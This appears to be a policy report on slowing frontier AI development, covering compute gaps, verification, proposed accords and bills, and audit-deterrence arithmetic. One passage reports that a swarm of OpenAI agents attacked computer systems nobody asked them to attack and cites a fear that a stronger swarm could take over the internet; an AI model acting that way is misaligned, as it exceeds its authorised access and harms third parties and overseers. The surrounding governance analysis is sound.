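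Chips are the main barrier to training a frontier model. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produces roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). One bottleneck is advanced memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of it in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

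In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the operational capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. Their estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

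Money is another barrier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. China's six leading firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Alibaba is richer than most of them, but Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that it planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

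Smuggling weakens the chip barrier. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If those chips were as efficient as OpenAI's at the end of 2025, they would amount to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or 17 times the capacity at Horinger, though older chips would provide less. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in nearby countries, and that in November the American government and AI companies moved to restrict smuggling, renting and distillation together.

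These barriers seem likely to keep the number of frontier developers small for several years, but they do much less to limit how many developers can later reach today's level.

### What outsiders can see

Targeted sanctions need evidence about individual developers, and only some of the available signals provide it.

| Signal | What outsiders can learn | Main source of error | Whose conduct it shows |
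| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip production and sales | Total capacity by maker, and roughly by country | Smuggling and resale | Mostly aggregate, unless sellers record every buyer |
| Data centres | Location, size and rough opening date | Which chips are inside | The site's owner, who may not be the developer |
| Power use | Whether a site is running | Training and serving customers both use power | The site's owner |
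| Training runs | Approximate compute, usually after release | Companies publish few details | An individual developer |
| Released models | Abilities, which anyone with access can test | Tests may not reflect real-world ability | An individual developer |
| Unreleased models | Very little without inside access | Companies choose what to disclose | An individual developer, if evaluators get access |
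| Algorithmic progress | How quickly the cost of a given ability falls | Secret methods appear late or never | Mostly aggregate |
| Staff reports | Particular projects and decisions | Silence, misunderstandings and grudges | An individual developer |

Large data centres are the easiest of these to observe. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images of Horinger and estimated how much heat the units could remove. This gave a capacity of 286 megawatts for the four buildings with dense cooling equipment. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above a tower helped show that buildings were running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

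Each step adds error. The 90% range for Horinger's capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. That is precise enough to show that Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2, but not to check whether a developer has kept a promise to cut compute by a fifth.

Outsiders also can't tell from a building whose models are trained there. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. The estimates for individual developers therefore vary in precision. The top of the range is 1.3 times the bottom for SpaceX, but 2.5 times for Google DeepMind and 2.7 times for Meta, because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips among uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses compute unless something like a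 "know your customer" scheme requires sellers to identify their buyers.

Public estimates of the compute used in training runs are even less precise. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Suppose an agreement limits training compute. An honest developer uses half the limit, a cheat uses three times the limit, and outsiders raise an alarm whenever their estimate exceeds the limit. The table assumes that 90% of estimates fall within their grade's factor of the true value, and that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

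| Estimate accurate to within a factor of | Honest developers wrongly flagged | Cheats caught | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 15% | 95% | 6.3 |
| 10 | 31% | 78% | 2.5 |
| 30 | 37% | 70% | 1.9 |

In the earlier model, two developers respond to a public alarm. If cheating doubles a period's payoff, the alarm must be more than twice as likely after a breach as without one. The best public estimates easily meet this condition, but the worst do not. All of the estimates also depend on somebody announcing the AI model, because a database of public models leaves out secret ones.

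Public evidence is also often slow. Epoch AI published its estimates of December 2025 compute use nine months later, which is longer than the break-even delay of about seven and a half months calculated earlier for a fast-moving industry. An inspectorate with access to company records could be much quicker, and it would need to be, because large training runs can finish quickly. If chips run at about 40% of their maximum speed, Horinger could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks, and OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have done it in less than two days.

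The largest gap in what outsiders can observe is unreleased models. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and outsiders can't test the results until OpenAI releases a model. Some models reach only a few people outside the company, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected partners in April 2026.

Outsiders can't always see improvements in algorithms, which let developers achieve more with the same compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year of better algorithms would help a developer as much as having 2.8 times the compute, and recent progress has probably been faster. An agreement that limits compute would need to lower the limit regularly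 or also measure what models can do.

Employees can see activity that satellites cannot, and many are willing to speak publicly. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. Supporting a policy is much easier than reporting an employer, but a large project has many people who could report a breach. If 200 people know about a breach and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 87%, compared with 10% if only ten people know. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may need to know about a breach.

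Staff also make mistakes. If 20 developers each have 1,000 employees, and one employee in 1,000 files a mistaken report each year, inspectors will receive about 20 mistaken reports a year. They could investigate that many, but it would be a mistake to punish a developer based on one report.

### Ways of checking an agreement

*Verification* usually means checking whether the other parties are complying, and proposals differ mainly in how much access they require. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, examines how several possible agreements could be verified under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can check compliance.

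AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) sets out the proposal that needs the most access, "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries. They could question staff, examine equipment, and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but could not change anything. AI systems would help them search the records.

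Supporters of inspections say that no new technology is needed, since companies already keep most of the necessary records, and they compare the inspections to American and Russian inspectors counting each other's warheads. But inspectors who can read a company's code also learn how to build its models. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between transparency and security in arms control. AI Frontiers argues that rival states can steal these secrets anyway. This argument is strongest if rivals have already stolen nearly all of them. If American companies still have secrets that China lacks, inspections would give away some of their advantage, and the American government might refuse for that reason.

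Inspectors inside known companies would also need assurance that no large projects exist elsewhere. AI Frontiers proposes requiring the main chip producers to hand over their production and sales records, then comparing the totals with the compute that companies declare. Satellite images and power data would provide a further check. The plan is easier to carry out because few companies make advanced chips.

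How accurately chips must be counted depends on the limit. Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. A 1% undercount of those shipments would miss 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. If the largest runs have kept growing at their historical rate since xAI released Grok-3 in early 2025, they will reach about 10²⁸ FLOP by early 2027, and a run of that size would take the uncounted chips 40 years. A fairly inaccurate count can therefore still protect a limit near the size of the largest runs, but a low, fixed limit requires a much more accurate count.

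Counting new chips is also easier than finding those already sold. A register that began in 2027 would initially omit the restricted chips already in China unless their owners declared them.

Auditors could instead check how each company uses its compute. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. Auditors with extensive access would check these shares. Because the safety work would be public, auditors would not have to decide whether each project was really about safety.

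Lifland and colleagues think the American government could impose a form of pacing today with little preparation, although they call their proposals tentative and worked on them for less than a week. A weakness of using percentages is that the remaining compute grows as the fleet grows. The remaining 5% of OpenAI's compute in December 2025 would have been about 87,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Horinger's entire operational capacity. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose measuring models' abilities, including those of unreleased models, and adjusting the percentages in response.

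Lifland and colleagues also propose letting companies use an AI model in their own AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Another option is to set a maximum level of risk, with independent assessors judging the risk. They consider this the best system in principle, but say it would take longer to prepare and depend on subjective judgements.

Technical checks could reveal less to a rival than human inspectors do. For example, a check could verify that a data centre is only running existing models, not training new ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out standards that such a check would have to meet to slow training substantially, and its author knows of no prototype that meets them. It is still unclear whether governments could deploy such a check quickly. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues for developing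 this technology so that neither country has to trust the other naively.

| Method | Claimed readiness | Main cost | Main weak point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors inside companies | Available now | Rivals learn commercial and military secrets | Covers only known projects |
| Chip accounting | Mostly existing records | Chip makers disclose their customers | Chips already sold or smuggled |
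| Audits of compute use | Simple versions available now | Less compute for the company's own research | A fixed share of a growing fleet also grows |
| Limits based on assessed risk | Needs more preparation | Skilled independent assessors | Subjective judgements |
| Technical checks on chips' activity | Unproven | Research, then changes to data centres | No prototype known to meet the proposed standards |

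The monitoring methods governments could use soonest reveal the most, so a government that wants an agreement quickly may have to accept less secrecy. Most inspection costs also grow with the number of companies, but for 10 to 20 companies they would be small compared with what those companies spend on compute.

### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company against a detailed rubric, using only its public disclosures.

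The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero there, so the other five averaged about 54%.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail, so a zero doesn't show whether it neglected its promise or kept it without publishing evidence. The scores are therefore weak evidence that companies cheat, but they are strong evidence that outsiders often can't tell whether companies keep their promises, particularly about security, which determines how easily others can steal a model.

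Disclosure also varies between countries. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Those labs had not signed the White House commitments, so they broke no promise by not publishing. But unless an agreement that included them required disclosure, it would start with even less public evidence about their conduct than about the American companies' conduct.

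## Proposals to slow AI development, tested against a growing number of developers

The promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 covered safety testing and security, not the speed of development. Since July 2026, people inside and outside the industry have proposed ways to control how fast AI advances. How well each proposal would work with more developers depends mainly on who has to comply, who checks them, and what happens to those who break the rules.

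### Promises from inside the industry

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development as AI systems take over more of the research. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic.

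The statement does not commit any company to slow down, but it may reduce strategic uncertainty. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it partly because it helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. The statement probably does less to encourage cooperation than the unrestricted conversations that produced cooperation in laboratory groups.

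Dario Amodei also signed, although he had called a substantial slowdown untenable in January. In September, he explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) what had convinced him that AI companies must slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

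Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, a team of outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, who check its training processes as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
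3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's direction within nine hours of the essay's publication, but they had not agreed on what "slow" meant.

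Embedded evaluators suit a growing industry fairly well, because each new developer gets its own team, which gives the other developers separate evidence about it. But the number of skilled evaluators has to grow with the number of developers, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also send them away.

### An accord without a penalty

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results.

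The accord covers the five American developers with the most compute, but no Chinese company. It creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Amodei called it only "a start".

In December the companies agreed to dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

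- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an auditor and announces a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards in place.

The White House says the companies will also "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the end of January (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

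The accord has the same weakness as the whaling convention, whose inspectors worked for the governments they inspected. Each AI company hires its own auditor, and a bad report carries no fixed penalty. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Regular meetings helped sugar refiners and pairs of players in laboratory experiments deal with suspected breaches, so the companies' meetings may prove more useful than the audits if they are used to discuss doubtful evidence.

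### What the law could require

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published a domestic plan in August. The 70% and 25% minimums for how companies use their compute are one of its four options. Lifland and colleagues would start by pausing improvements to frontier models until other controls were ready. The government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. In the long run, they prefer a limit on risk, such as 1% existential risk per month for each company.

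That example shows how an individual limit can fail as an industry grows. If five companies each create a 1% risk of catastrophe a month, and the risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe within a year is 45%. With 20 companies it is 91%. A government that wanted to keep the total at 1% a month would have to limit each of 20 companies to about 0.05%, and lower that limit whenever another company joined. Assessors would probably struggle to measure such small risks.

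*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. It rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest, because the act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing them. The sponsors also promise civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

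The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, it will be about ten times as large by then.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The original version, introduced in July, set duties by a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). This approach spares small companies unnecessary work, but a small developer with a very efficient training method might escape the checks it most needs.

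Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Training a model faster than agreed would not alone meet that test, so the government could not use this power to enforce an agreed pace.

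Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that goes much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry, according to Maura Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

### What a deal with China might cover

According to ABC News, Amodei described several possible levels of international agreement. The easiest might be for governments to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and setting a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

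The proposals that are politically hardest to agree on have the fewest parties that could cheat. Thousands of organisations can adapt an open-weight model for a dangerous use, while only three to five companies can currently advance the frontier. A speed limit on frontier development would therefore be much easier to monitor once governments had agreed to it. Amodei compares it to Cold War limits on missiles, although his company has noted that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos.

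By November the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The two governments could use a hotline to discuss a suspicious signal before responding, though it would not limit anyone's training. Lifland and colleagues also want domestic pacing to become international as early as possible.

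| Proposal | Who must comply | Who checks, and what | Cost of a breach | How a new developer comes in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators, as Anthropic began them | Companies that volunteer | Outside teams check models, training and safety practices | Bad publicity | It volunteers |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Internal teams, hired auditors and board committees check each company's controls | Damage to reputation | It chooses to sign |
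| AI Futures Project's plan | American frontier companies | Outside auditors check compute use or assess risk | Whatever the government sets | The law covers it |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Government evaluators check models against federal standards | Civil penalties, liability or a blocked release | The law covers it |
| MONITOR Act | Developers releasing advanced models | Independent organisations check models | No permission to release | It applies for approval |
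| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier developers | Independent organisations evaluate models | The government may block a dangerous model | The law covers it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier developers | Registered evaluators, whom companies may pay, check companies and models | The government may block a model that poses an imminent, severe risk | The law covers it |
| International speed limit | Governments that join | Inspectors whom the governments would have to agree on | The others may resume racing | Its government joins |

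### Whose interests pacing serves

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. Anthropic's draft bill lends his view some support. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop.

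Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But a restraint agreement does not need generous members. Repeated-game theory assumes that every party is selfish, and the citric acid producers were not acting in the public interest. If a proposal benefits the leader, its rivals can ask for different terms, but they cannot rely on the leader's good intentions to ensure that it complies.

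Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is therefore more serious. Banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. AI evaluators without that backing might depend on money from the companies they inspect, or might earn far less than the employees around them and hope to be hired. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

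The cost of evaluators need not be an obstacle. Karpf says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Paying ten evaluators that much at each of ten companies would cost $40 million a year, or $400 million for a hundred companies. The larger sum is about 4% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. A public body could collect a levy, choose the evaluators and bar them for several years from working for any company they had inspected. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, supports a law requiring independent monitors at every AI company.

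### Competition law

An agreement to slow down is legally risky because it resembles a cartel. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts usually condemn a bare agreement to limit output without asking whether it did any good. Safety is a weak defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

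Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. These positions are compatible because a company can admit evaluators or delay its own model without consulting anyone, and companies can probably set common safety tests if they do so openly. They take a much greater legal risk if they agree on how much compute each may use.

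Congress could exempt the agreement from antitrust law, or it could impose the limit itself, since a company that obeys a federal limit is not conspiring with its rivals. A federal limit would also work better as new developers appear, because they would have to comply without negotiating with the existing ones. The companies would still have to avoid exchanging sensitive plans, so they could send their records to a regulator that publishes only whether each company complied. This would also make it harder for rivals to steal secrets.

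### China and open-weight models

On the day Amodei's September essay came out, David Sacks, a former Trump official, promoted the argument that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees and writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead.

If American developers are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the Chinese developers catch up after a year. The American frontier is then six months behind where it would have been. A smaller cut would take longer to use up the lead but gain the same six months. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, which is more than a slowdown in the democracies alone would provide.

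The delay would be longer if, as Lifland and colleagues argue, an American slowdown also slowed China. If China slows by a fraction k of the American slowdown, the total delay before China catches up is the lead divided by 1 − k. A six-month lead gives a delay of one year if k is one half, and two years if k is three quarters. Nobody has a good measurement of k, and it would probably fall as Chinese developers relied more on their own research. Export controls could help by slowing China directly, but they might also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

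No proposal to slow AI development can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A limit on frontier training could still delay the next generation of open models, but that would only postpone the danger unless governments and companies used the delay to repair software and prepare for misuse.

### Is a slowdown worth having?

A slowdown could also delay cures. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does support pacing, which is consistent with this view if slower progress preserves most of the benefits and gives researchers time to prevent a disaster.

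Amodei also thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now expects researchers to learn a great deal from current models. But slowing releases achieves little if companies use the time to prepare a larger advance in private.

Berkowitz reports that Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show their proposals to be a bid for regulatory capture. But a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The dare is fairer for steps that require little sacrifice, such as giving evaluators access, which Anthropic has done.

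### Ten audits a quarter

Suppose a regulator sets a legal cap on the size of training runs. However many developers there are, it can audit at most ten each quarter, chosen at random and audited once each. An audit finds 90% of breaches. A developer gains 1 by exceeding the cap and keeps the gain even if caught, so to deter a breach, the penalty must be at least 1 divided by the chance of being caught.

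| Developers | Chance of an audit each quarter | Chance of catching a breach | Smallest penalty that deters it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 50% | 45% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10% | 9% | 11.1 |

With N developers, where N is at least ten, the necessary penalty is N/9. It rises steadily as developers join, and no particular number of them makes deterrence impossible. But a penalty just sufficient for ten developers deters nobody when there are twenty. The rules therefore have to increase either the penalty or the number of audits as developers join. Charging each developer for its own audits would increase the number of audits automatically.

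Higher penalties do more harm when an audit is wrong. Suppose audits also wrongly find a breach at 2% of the honest developers they check. The necessary penalties rise slightly, to 1.14 for ten developers and 11.4 for a hundred. In both cases, an honest developer loses about 0.02 a quarter on average, and there is one false finding across the industry about every 15 months. But a wrongly penalized developer pays ten times as much when there are a hundred developers. Small companies might not survive that, so they would need a right of appeal or a second audit before the penalty took effect.

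The penalty also has an upper limit. Suppose the worst penalty is permanent exclusion from the agreement's benefits, which are worth 1 a quarter. In the fast-moving industry assumed earlier (r = 0.1 and h = 1), δ is 0.76 per quarter, and an excluded developer loses future benefits worth 3.2. Ten audits are then enough for at most 28 developers. In the slower industry (h = 0.2), an excluded developer loses 12.8, and ten audits are enough for at most 115 developers.

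A regulator has several ways to make do with smaller penalties. The table gives the smallest penalty that deters a breach under each.

| Arrangement | 10 developers | 20 developers | 100 developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten audits a quarter | 1.1 | 2.2 | 11.1 |
| Fifty audits a quarter | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Ten audits, with chip controls that leave at most 12 developers able to exceed the cap | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
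| Ten audits, plus groups that catch and report half of their members' breaches | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| The same groups, if they conceal half of what they find | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.1 |

Adding auditors is the simplest remedy, and the cost grows only in proportion to the number of developers. Chip controls would make the same number of auditors more effective. If only 12 of 100 developers can get enough chips to exceed the cap, the auditors can concentrate on those 12, provided that sales records are accurate and the other 88 cannot pool their chips. Chip makers could also refuse to supply a developer that broke the rules. A developer that could not expand would fall to about a fifth of its rivals' scale within a year if their largest training runs kept growing at their recent rate.

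The last two rows assume that groups of developers police their own members, independently of the regulator. This works only if the groups report what they find. With a hundred developers, a group that conceals a breach faces the same 9% chance of discovery, so the penalty must be 11 times the group's gain from concealment to deter it.

The regulator could instead audit the groups. If a hundred developers form ten groups, ten audits a quarter would cover every group's records. If each audit finds 90% of concealed breaches, a penalty of only 1.1 times the gain would deter concealment, as with ten developers. But auditing a group's records would take more work than auditing one company's, and a group might never write down what it wanted to hide. National regulators could form such groups, but outsiders would also need to look for forbidden work that had moved elsewhere, as the Ugandan villages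 show.

### Where the arithmetic stops working

If one forbidden training run could bring a decisive lead or a catastrophe, as in the earlier breakout models, a fine of 11 deters no better than a fine of 1, and only the chance of stopping the run in time matters. Even if audits could interrupt a run, ten audits a quarter would miss 10% of attempts if there were ten developers and 91% if there were a hundred.

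Quarterly audits would often come too late, because the largest computing fleets can complete a substantial training run in days. A regulator would need to monitor the largest data centres continuously and have the power to shut down a run immediately. Limiting the number of sites where such a run is possible would help more than raising fines.

A developer may also be unable to pay a penalty large enough to deter it. If exceeding the cap would gain it $1 billion, the necessary penalty with a hundred developers is about $11 billion, which a new company may not have. The regulator could require a deposit or insurance before allowing large training runs, which would solve the problem for companies that could afford it. It would also keep the others out and so protect established companies from competition, in line with Karpf's objection.

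A developer outside any participating country's jurisdiction faces no audits or fines. Its chance of being caught stays at zero even if the United States adds auditors or organises American companies into groups. Participating countries can still restrict its chips, its access to rented data centres and its trade with their companies. If it already has enough chips to exceed the cap, those countries have to either persuade its government to join or limit their own slowdown to what their lead allows.
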